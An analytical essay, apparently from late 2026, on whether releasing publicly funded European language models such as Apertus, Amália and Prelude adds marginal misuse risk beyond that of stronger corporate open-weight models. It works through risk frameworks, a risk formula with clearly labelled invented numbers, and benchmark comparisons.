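# The marginal risk of releasing publicly funded language models that trail corporate open models

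## Publicly funded language models and what they release

A public model is a language model built wholly or largely with public money or on public supercomputers. Switzerland, Portugal and the European Union have each paid for at least one, and anyone may download these models for free and run them on their own machines. The developers, mostly universities and research centres, tend to publish more than companies do. They often release the training text and code along with the finished model so that outsiders can inspect the work and build on it. People with bad intentions can also download the models, so releasing them raises a question of safety as well as public spending.

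### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the predictions become good. Developers state a model's size as the number of weights, also called parameters, so "8B" in a model's name means 8 billion. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has these files can run the model, and with some skill modify it, without asking the developer.

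Most of the computing goes into a long first stage of training on trillions of tokens, mainly from the web. This stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, since both are plausible continuations. To make an assistant, developers then fine-tune the base model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. They usually also teach the model to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning.

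Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Refusals are one kind, and removing dangerous material from the training text is another. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

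Publishing the weights permanently removes most of that control. A company can correct or switch off a model that exists only on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies on other people's machines. The Swiss team behind the public model Apertus faces a mild form of this problem when people ask it to delete their personal data from the model. According to the model's documentation page, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the team's answer is to publish new weights at least twice a year and "strongly advise" users to download them every six months, but it cannot make them do so. Third parties also make their own copies. For example, layerx-labs' *AMALIA-9B-0626-DPO-GGUF* is a repackaged version of Portugal's public model, partly in compressed formats that suit an ordinary computer, and it would remain if the Portuguese developers took down their own page. Publishing the weights also weakens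 safeguards, because a person who holds the weights controls both the model and everything around it, and can remove protections more easily than a customer of an online service could.

### Open-weight and fully open

A model is open-weight if its developer lets people download the weights, even if everything else stays private. A corporate open model is one whose weights a company has published. The best-known families are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation, so that others can see what went into it and, with enough computing power, train it again. A model's recipe is the code, settings, data mix and logs needed to retrain it.

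Many releases are only partly open. The OSAI Index, a European register of open-source AI models, breaks openness down into 14 questions. One is whether the developer has documented and released the data for the base model, and another is whether it has done the same for the version that people talk to. Others concern the weights of each version, the training code, the hardware and whether a recognised open-source licence covers the whole project. A developer can do well on some of these and poorly on others, so readers can learn little from the label "open" alone about what has been released.

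Releasing a model's weights has different safety implications from releasing its training data and recipes because they help different people. Weights are useful to anyone who wants to run a model, while data and recipes mainly help people with the means to train one.

### Three public models

Apertus is the largest of the recent European examples. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it on 2 September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The launch statement, *APERTUS* (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, 2025), lists CSCS and the ETH Board, which oversees the federal institutes, as funders. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps supercomputer, an allocation that also covers research on models for particular fields. The telecommunications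 company Swisscom also contributed.

The Swiss team trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. The launch statement says the data covers more than 1,000 languages, while *Apertus*, the peer-reviewed account of the project by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, gives a figure of about 1,800. The team used only openly available text and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of automated collection, even if they did so after their text was collected. It also filtered out personal data and toxic content, and chose a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier open models whose developers released weights without a reproducible account of the data.

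Apertus meets the strict definition of a fully open model about as well as any large model does. The team published the data, source code, documentation and weights, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people modify the model, pass it on and sell products based on it. OSAI Index editors reviewed the release in September 2025 and found the data, weights and code available. One of the few gaps they recorded was the lack of a peer-reviewed paper, which the team filled in July 2026.

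On 24 July 2026, ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released Apertus 1.5, which they made by training the original model further, on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller version and 2 trillion for the larger. It accepts images and audio as well as text, and users can choose to have it reason through a problem before answering. To download it from the team's page, users must accept a usage policy and share a username and email address. Swiss AI released the weights first and, on the model's page, promised the technical report, the training pipelines and the intermediate checkpoints for "the coming weeks".

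Portugal's Amália is a much smaller project. A consortium of Portuguese universities and research centres released it on 1 July 2026. According to NOVA FCT's *AMALIA* (2026), a statement from one of the universities, the project had 5.5 million euros of initial funding from Portugal's Recovery and Resilience Plan and involved around 60 researchers. The government has announced a further 1.5 million euros for 2027.

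The consortium reduced the computing it needed by starting from EuroLLM-9B, an existing European model with 9 billion parameters, and redoing the last phase of its base training with more Portuguese text. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of about 107 billion tokens for this phase. Only 5.8 billion of those came from Arquivo.pt, the Portuguese web archive, and the team filtered 195 terabytes of archived pages to get them. Most of the rest was EuroLLM's own training text, longer documents and computer code.

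This phase took 80 hours on 256 processors, and the two rounds of fine-tuning that followed took another 88 hours on 64. The total is roughly 26,000 processor-hours, several hundred times less than the Alps budget behind Apertus. The comparison is loose, since the Swiss figure covers other projects and the Portuguese one leaves out failed attempts and all the computing that went into EuroLLM, but it gives an idea of how much computing a developer saves by building on published weights.

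Amália has modest safeguards. Examples of safe answers to harmful requests made up less than 1% of the text in the first round of fine-tuning. The second round, which trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, also included safety examples. On the model's documentation page, AMALIA LLM's *AMALIA-9B-0626-SFT*, the consortium cautions that this tuning reduces harmful output but does not eliminate it, and tells developers to add their own protections.

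Accounts differ on how open Amália is. Simplício and colleagues call it fully open, and The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* reported that the weights, datasets and code were all released under an open licence. The licence appears to be Apache 2.0, based on the repackaged copy from layerx-labs. However, the consortium's documentation page lists only the two fine-tuning datasets as released. It describes the sources of the base-training text but does not offer that text for download. If the web-archive portion of that text remains private, Amália is not quite fully open in the strict sense, though it is much more open than a typical corporate model.

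The third model, Prelude 9B, is the first official one from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the European Union co-funds through its Digital Europe Programme. Unlike the Portuguese team, the consortium trained its model from scratch, using 1,024 processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo and about 10 trillion tokens. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of the text, and other languages share the remaining 20%, according to the announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. The announcement gives the total as 35 languages, while the project page, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, gives 36.

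OpenEuroLLM has published its model weights, intermediate checkpoints, training configuration and code, training logs and evaluation results under Apache 2.0. It has also released the training data, except the data for the final phase, which it says it is still preparing.

Unlike the other two, Prelude is so far only a base model. Nobody has yet trained it to hold a conversation or refuse requests, which matters for safety because anyone who downloads it today has no refusals to remove. OpenEuroLLM says the model lacks this training and advises against deploying it as a chatbot without further fine-tuning and safety measures. Releasing a base model is common practice, and the Swiss team also published Apertus in base form alongside the fine-tuned version. A fine-tuned Prelude should follow within weeks, and the consortium has begun work on a model with 32 billion parameters.

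### What the developers want

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said at the release of version 1.5 that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", meaning the most capable models at a given time. Schlag said the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations of any size can build on. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS cite the Canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel that runs the model on its own equipment.

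Portuguese officials speak more of sovereignty. Portugal Global, the country's trade and investment agency, says Amália's goals include processing sensitive data within Portugal and promoting European Portuguese, which differs from the Brazilian variety that dominates online. Government of Portugal's *LLM AMALIA shows Portugal’s potential* (2026), an account of the launch, reports that Prime Minister Luís Montenegro linked the project to Europe's strategic autonomy. The ambitions for the model itself are narrower. In the news agency Lusa's *Amália LLM available for anyone working in AI* (2026), Paulo Dimas, who heads Portugal's Centre for Responsible AI, describes Amália as a specialised system for particular applications, not a conversational one like ChatGPT. OpenEuroLLM offers Prelude as a research foundation for others to fine-tune and warns against using it for high-stakes decisions.

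These teams use corporate open models in their own work. OpenEuroLLM closely modelled Prelude's architecture on that of Qwen 3. The Amália consortium used Google's Gemma 3 to generate much of its Portuguese fine-tuning data, after finding it the best open model for European Portuguese, and used a DeepSeek model to produce safety examples. Fraudsters, hackers and hostile governments can also download these corporate models for free, and the best of them are more capable than Apertus, Amália or Prelude. The marginal risk of releasing a weaker model therefore depends on what it adds for someone who could already use a stronger one to do harm.

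## Marginal risk and the argument built on it

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Bengio and colleagues give a similar definition in the International AI Safety Report. For Apertus or Amália, marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world where anybody can download the model and one where nobody can but everything else is the same, including the corporate open models already in circulation.

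The common defence of public models is that this difference is small. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this argument about open models in general in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely duplicates capabilities people can already get cheaply, and that releases well below the frontier need only light measures, such as simplified testing and industry self-governance. The authors work at Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes model weights and so has an interest in the question.

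### Absolute risk, uplift and diffusion

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), safety-oriented risk management traditionally starts from absolute risk, judged by how severe and how likely a harm is, while many AI organisations now rely on marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline. A release can have a small marginal risk even when the absolute risk is large and growing.

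Marginal risk is usually easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability. Evaluators can still compare two models on the same test. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues, the difference should be stated as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

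Uplift is the improvement in a person's success at a task that comes from using a model. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with web search alone, 30% with a public model and 40% with a corporate open model. The public model gives an uplift of 20 percentage points over web search, but its marginal risk is zero for novices who could use the corporate model instead. Most studies, however, measure uplift over the web. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes this about studies of weapons and cyber risks, and suggests that comparing a new model with other available models could be more valuable for judging the marginal risk of releasing it.

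Diffusion is the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it. A release can cause diffusion without advancing the state of the art, since the best model stays as good as it was while more people can use something close to it. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups by what they can do with downloaded weights:

- Ordinary users run the model as it comes, or with bypass tricks that others have published.
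- Skilled developers can fine-tune it on a single machine.
- Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

A single release reaches all potential users at once, and a professional team can remove the model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. This wider access adds to marginal risk only if some of these users had no equally good model before.

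### The framework of Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing marginal risk that much later work on open models cites. They adapted it from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps. One of the authors' own applications concerns sexual images that somebody has digitally altered to show a real person without that person's consent:

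1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. People have long used Photoshop for this purpose, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram, which relied on simpler techniques than today's models, produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
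3. Establish the existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the tuned version, non-experts find it much easier to use than Photoshop. Companies that keep their models closed can enforce restrictions, which users of open models easily get around. The authors cite several incidents with clear harm to victims.
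5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk. The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically stop their spread. Acting against the specially tuned versions, and against people who distribute the images, is more feasible.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. People will go on misusing models that are already public even if later ones have robust safeguards, and images can circulate on small or encrypted platforms.

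Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose a considerable marginal risk in this case. Older software had already made the same abuse possible, but open models reduced the skill and time it took. An older tool that could do the same job may therefore not be an equal alternative, and an assessor has to ask how much skill and time a particular person would need to use it.

The authors reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software flaws, judging the marginal risk low. Attackers already had free tools for this, the authors knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws. Their judgement rested on the stated assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. They made it in February 2024, when Llama 2 was among the best-known open models,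 so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The paper's main finding was that most of the earlier studies it examined were incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered every step. On the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, four of the studies offered nothing and two offered only part of what was needed. For example, a study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write but did not examine the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is likely to be the larger expense. Gaps like these help explain why experts disagreed so sharply. In a summary of the paper, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says that researchers without a clear shared method can end up talking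 past each other.

Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it does not show on its own that open models increase the risk to society. It does not show that they are safe either, which defenders of open release sometimes overlook. The evidence has remained thin since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear, and Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

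The framework has limits that its authors acknowledge. It is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or account for what society loses when a developer holds a model back. It also covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

Kapoor and colleagues mostly consider how much risk open models as a class add to that from closed models and older technology, whereas the defence of public models depends on how much risk one more open model adds to that from the models already available. The two can differ, since a tenth open image model that is no better than the first nine may add almost no risk, even if open image models together have done considerable harm. The choice of comparison is disputed, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that company policies are inconsistent about it.

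### A formula for a single release

To make the comparison exact, take one task *t*, such as writing fraudulent emails, and one actor *a*, such as a criminal group. Let new(*t*) be the new model's score on the task. Let alt(*a*, *t*) be the score of the strongest available alternative, meaning the best tool for that task that the actor could obtain and run without the new release. The capability that the release adds is then:

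C(*a*, *t*) = max(0, new(*t*) − alt(*a*, *t*))

A negative difference counts as zero because an actor with a better tool has no reason to use a worse one. Marginal risk is a sum over all actors and tasks:

R = Σₐ Σₜ n(*a*, *t*) × Δp(*a*, *t*) × h(*a*, *t*)

Here n is the number of attempts in a given period, Δp is the amount by which the release raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the severity of the harm when one does. If the release adds no capability for some actor and task, Δp is zero and so is that term of the sum. Otherwise, the size of Δp depends on the task. For example, fifteen extra points may get a hacker past the one last step they are stuck on but do nothing for a propagandist whose main problem is reaching an audience.

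Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate risk from nearly the same parts, multiplying the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They stress that a test score measures capability, which is only a source of risk, so they ask experts how a given score would change the chance of success at each step of an attack, and record each answer as a range. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. It calls the added risk "marginal" too, but compares a world where every attacker makes full use of AI with one where there is no significant use, so its results do not give the marginal risk of releasing one more model.

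OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, matches the formula more closely. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's researchers compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models on biological and cyber tasks and judged the marginal risk of release to be small. They concede that they considered only test scores, and that a model could also add risk by being easier to fine-tune or run, or by making fewer errors. They also trained gpt-oss for misuse but lacked the resources to do the same to every model they compared it with. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, which if anything strengthens their conclusion.

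Scores for a public model should likewise reflect what a capable user could get out of it. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open weights by the worst case after fine-tuning rather than by the model's behavior at release. For a fair comparison, an assessor would have to allow the same fine-tuning for the corporate model. One that is poor at Romansh today might improve a good deal after training on a few million words of the language.

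The formula can also understate risk because of what it simplifies. It holds the number of attempts fixed, although a heavily publicised national model might attract people who would never have looked for one. It assumes that an actor uses a single tool for each task, whereas Williams and colleagues warn that two models with different strengths may together enable harm that neither could alone. It covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents such as a chatbot giving bad health advice. Accidents become more common as more people are exposed, so a new model can cause more of them even if a stronger one is already available to everybody.

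### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A public model and a corporate open model are each scored from 0 to 100 on four tests. The corporate model is the actor's strongest alternative to the public model on all four.

| Task | Public model | Corporate open model | Added capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 20 | 55 | 0 |
| Finding software flaws | 10 | 70 | 0 |
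| Persuasion in English | 50 | 65 | 0 |
| Text in a small language | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Average | 37.5 | 61.25 | |

The public model trails by almost 24 points on average, but this average hides a gain of 15 points on the last task. The large deficits elsewhere do not cancel out that gain, since being worse at finding software flaws does not make the model less useful to a propagandist who writes in the small language.

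To turn the 15 points into risk, suppose that fraudsters attempt 200 scams a year in the small language, that the better text raises their chance of success from 4% to 5%, and that each successful scam costs its victims 10,000 euros. The release then leads to two more successful scams a year, so the marginal risk is 20,000 euros a year.

Severity can matter much more than the size of the gap. Suppose the public model were instead slightly ahead in laboratory troubleshooting, and this raised the chance of success by one in a million for each of five attempts a year to cause an epidemic. If an epidemic costs 10 billion euros, the expected harm is 50,000 euros a year, more than double the expected harm from the scams. Estimating a change of one in a million is close to impossible, so the argument for public models depends heavily on their adding nothing on the most dangerous tasks.

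The result also depends on the actor. Suppose a lone fraudster's computer can run the public model but not the large corporate one, and the best corporate model it can run scores 35, 30, 45 and 40 on the four tests. For this person, the public model adds 5 points on English persuasion and 30 on text in the small language, but still nothing on the laboratory and software tasks.

Real developers have looked at the kind of task on which the public model leads here. Before releasing the first version of Apertus, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS tested it by hand for dangers such as biological and chemical weapons, and for its suitability for information operations (covert propaganda campaigns) in languages with little online text. The team found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay. The formula also requires giving the same tasks to the best corporate open models and comparing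 the results.

### The argument in five premises

The defence of public models is more convincing when its parts are separate, because different conclusions depend on different parts. It has five premises:

1. Public models trail corporate open models on every capability that matters for serious harm.
2. Whoever could misuse a public model can get and run a stronger corporate one at similar cost.
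3. The training data and recipes that come with a public model add little further risk.
4. Public models have niche advantages, for instance in small languages, and these are real and mostly harmless.
5. Marginal risk is the right basis for deciding whether to release a model.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Publishing the weights adds little risk of serious harm | 1 and 2 |
| Publishing everything adds little risk of any kind | 1, 2, 3 and the "mostly harmless" half of 4 |
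| Publishing everything does more good than harm | All of 1 to 4, or another source of benefit in place of the "real" half of 4 |
| A government is justified in publishing everything | The same premises, and 5 |

A defender of the release can concede some of the claims in the table without giving up the rest. If published recipes helped a hostile state train better models, a government could still release the weights and withhold the recipes. If some group of criminals could run only small models and the best small model were a public one, the defence would fail for that group but hold for others. Someone who rejects marginal risk as a basis for decisions can still accept the first three conclusions, which describe effects, but deny that they justify the release.

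Premise 1 has to hold for each task. The hypothetical public model satisfies it only if text in a small language does not matter for serious harm. Premise 4 makes the same claim in part, so in some cases if one premise fails, the other does too. A government that calls a language vital to national life when it asks for funding cannot easily treat propaganda in that language as minor when it assesses the risk.

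The existence of a better model on the internet is not enough to establish Premise 2. Williams and colleagues studied a similar claim by AI companies, some of which say they may relax their safeguards if a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that total misuse would stay the same only if malicious users know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. They consider both conditions questionable, because information about dangerous capabilities may not be public and models differ in the computing power and technical work they require.

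Both conditions seem more likely to hold for public models. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek are at least as well known as Apertus, and a person who can run one set of downloaded weights can usually run another of similar size. Size matters, as the lone fraudster's case shows, and so does whether the alternative is open. Tse and colleagues rank releases by their distance from the best closed models, but a criminal would find a closed model an imperfect substitute because its provider keeps control of it. Comparison with corporate open models is a more demanding test, and a public model that passes it has a stronger defence.

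Premise 5 is a claim about ethics and policy. In its favour, withholding a model can prevent only the harm that releasing it would have caused. If a fraudster would use a Chinese or American model instead, then keeping Amália private protects nobody and stops Portuguese schools and businesses from benefiting from it. Established regulators sometimes reason similarly. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art.

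They also give reasons for doubt. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor has had more fatal accidents. Their sharpest example is a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each company could truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine, but some courts would still hold all of the companies liable. If responsibility works like that, a government cannot excuse its part in a harm by showing that somebody else would have supplied the means. The example applies better to a public model that criminals use than to one they ignore in favour of something stronger. Other critics reject the concept more broadly. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* says it serves to justify unacceptable risks. There is also a dispute over whether small additions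 to risk build up across many releases.

Some releases can be defended without premise 2 or premise 5, because a model may be too weak to be dangerous whatever else is available. Bengio and colleagues say that for such models the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. OpenAI's researchers used both kinds of reasoning for gpt-oss, citing its absolute capability as well as its standing among open models. A government could do the same for a small model like Prelude. The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous becomes harder to make as public models improve, even if corporate models improve faster.

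### Marginal benefit

The same formula measures what a release adds for legitimate users. Attempts at misuse become attempts at useful work, and the severity of a harm becomes the value *v* of a success:

B = Σₐ Σₜ n(*a*, *t*) × Δp(*a*, *t*) × v(*a*, *t*)

Benefit, like risk, should be measured against the strongest available alternative. In the invented example, a student with access to both models would gain nothing from the public one in the laboratory, and neither would a would-be poisoner. On text in the small language, the public model adds 15 points for both translators and fraudsters. A model's outputs can add benefit or risk only at tasks where it outperforms the available alternatives, and there they may add both.

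So a defender cannot argue both that a public model is safe because it is generally weak and that it is worth funding because it is generally useful. If everyone can get something better, its outputs add little for honest users as well as malicious ones. The case for the outputs has to rest on particular tasks or users, and an assessor should look for risk there too.

Even when a model is the best available at a task, its marginal benefit and marginal harm can differ in size. Suppose that public offices use the model to translate 100,000 letters a year into the small language, that it raises the share of usable drafts from 60% to 70%, and that each extra usable draft saves 5 euros. The marginal benefit is 50,000 euros a year, against 20,000 euros of harm from the scams. If each successful scam cost 100,000 euros instead of 10,000, the harm would be four times the benefit. These figures are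 invented, and for real small languages the number of scam attempts and their chance of success would be hard to estimate.

Honest and dishonest users can also differ in which alternatives are open to them, and this gives public models their best chance of adding benefit without risk. A health ministry's rules, for example, might permit only models with documented, lawfully collected training data. The corporate model in the example, which scores 65 on English persuasion, does not qualify, and the best other permitted model scores 40. The public model scores 50, so it adds 10 points when the ministry writes leaflets to encourage vaccination. It adds nothing for a fraudster, who ignores such rules and uses the corporate model. This difference comes from the rules on training data; privacy alone would not create it, since the ministry could run either model on its own computers. Its value depends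 on how many organisations have such rules and follow them.

Public models may also be useful for reasons other than their outputs. Kapoor and colleagues note that some research is impossible with weights alone. To learn whether a model exaggerates the biases in its training text, for example, researchers need to see the text. A public model that is worse than its competitors at every task could still be worth funding because it allows such research, or because its recipe helps other teams train a better one. But those teams may include a rival state's, so both the benefit and the risk of publishing data and recipes need to be compared with what is already available.

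## How far public models trail the best corporate open models

The defence of public models starts from the premise that they trail corporate open models on every capability that matters for serious harm. The European public models are far behind in general ability. The premise is less certain for models small enough to run on a laptop, and general tests cannot establish it for every harmful task.

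### The strongest downloadable models

The Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains, combines nine sets of tasks into one score. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the firm's comparison page for open-weight models, showed these eleven:

| Model | Developer | Score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
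| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 20 | 27 billion | 27 billion |
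| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | 18 | 375 billion | 23 billion |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | NVIDIA | 14 | 120 billion | 12 billion |

Most of these models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Mistral Large 4, for instance, sends each token through 4 of its 128 experts and one more that all tokens share (Maier, *Le Chonk on the Scales*, 2026). The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model needs, and the number used for each token determines how much computation that token takes.

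Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads by 13 points, is very new. Moonshot AI launched it as a paid online service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. It follows July's Kimi K3, which according to Artificial Analysis (2026) had 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in the earlier K2 models.

The French company Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. In general ability, it is in the middle of the field. Downing reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) that it ranked behind models from Xiaomi, Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and it still does. It is relevant here mainly as a European corporate model, trained on text in more than 160 languages, including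 every official EU language.

Alibaba's entry, Qwen3.8 27B, is much smaller than the models above it. The company has offered several larger models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as online services, so people cannot always download the strongest Qwen model.

Llama no longer belongs in a comparison of the strongest models. Meta's current open model is Muse Spark Open (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and scored about the same as Mistral Large 4 in late October. Inkling 2 Small, also American, now scores higher. Llama is still useful for judging the first version of Apertus, because the two were rivals at the time.

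### The distance from the best closed models

A downloadable model is usually somewhat weaker than the best closed one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026) cites an average lag of about four months. The research group Epoch AI published that figure on 29 May, averaging over the period since January. The average gap on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, was 8 points, similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had measured a gap of three months and about 7 points.

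The gap between the best closed and open models has both narrowed and widened. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best closed model 6 points ahead of the best open ones on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, and by September Mozilla put the difference at 3 points.

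It also varies with the kind of work. Mozilla compared Kimi K3 with its closed rivals on several tasks, mostly using results that the vendors had produced themselves:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, K3 scored 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8.
- On FrontierSWE, which asks models to resolve real software-engineering tickets, K3 scored 81.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.6.
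- In professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess, and a lead of that size means that the better model should win about 63% of direct comparisons.

The largest difference in Mozilla's report is on long documents. When a million-token text contained several hidden facts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro retrieved 41%.

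On 27 October the gap on the Intelligence Index widened sharply because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. About 60% of the evaluations in version 5 are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), which the French site's AI agents wrote from another outlet's report, says that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell less, from the 55 that Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) to 46. Its distance from Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed.

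| Date | Measure | Gap between best closed and best open model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | about 7 points (average) | Epoch AI |
| 30 April 2026 | Intelligence Index | 6 points | Artificial Analysis |
| 29 May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 8 points (average since January) | Epoch AI |
| 1 September 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 5 points | Mozilla |
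| 1 September 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1.1 | 3 points | Mozilla |
| 27 October 2026 | Intelligence Index, version 5, published weights only | 26 points | Le Fil IA |
| 5 November 2026 | The same, after the release of Kimi's weights | 12 points | Artificial Analysis for Kimi, Le Fil IA for Opus 5.5 |

The last row uses Opus 5.5's October score. Closed developers have released new models since then, including Google's Gemini 4 Neon, so the current gap may be larger.

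The drop on private tests has at least two possible explanations. Developers of open models may have trained on material that resembles the public tests, which would inflate the models' earlier scores, or the new tests may require abilities in which closed models are stronger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern with different tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That makes some inflation plausible, though the private benchmarks may also measure different abilities.

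If Qwen or Kimi scores higher on public tests partly because it was trained for them, a public model without such training trails it by less in real ability than in test scores.

### From points to months

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts a model's score into a lag in months. An open model's lag is the time from the earliest date on which any closed model reached its score to its own release. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index in June 2026, and GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a lag of 3.4 months did not mean that GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the leader.

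In Epoch's data, a difference of a point or two in a model's score can change its estimated lag by months. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored only 150.0 in August 2025, so Kimi's lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 on 18 November, five months before Kimi's release. If Kimi had scored 150, its lag would have been measured from GPT-5 and would have been more than eight months.

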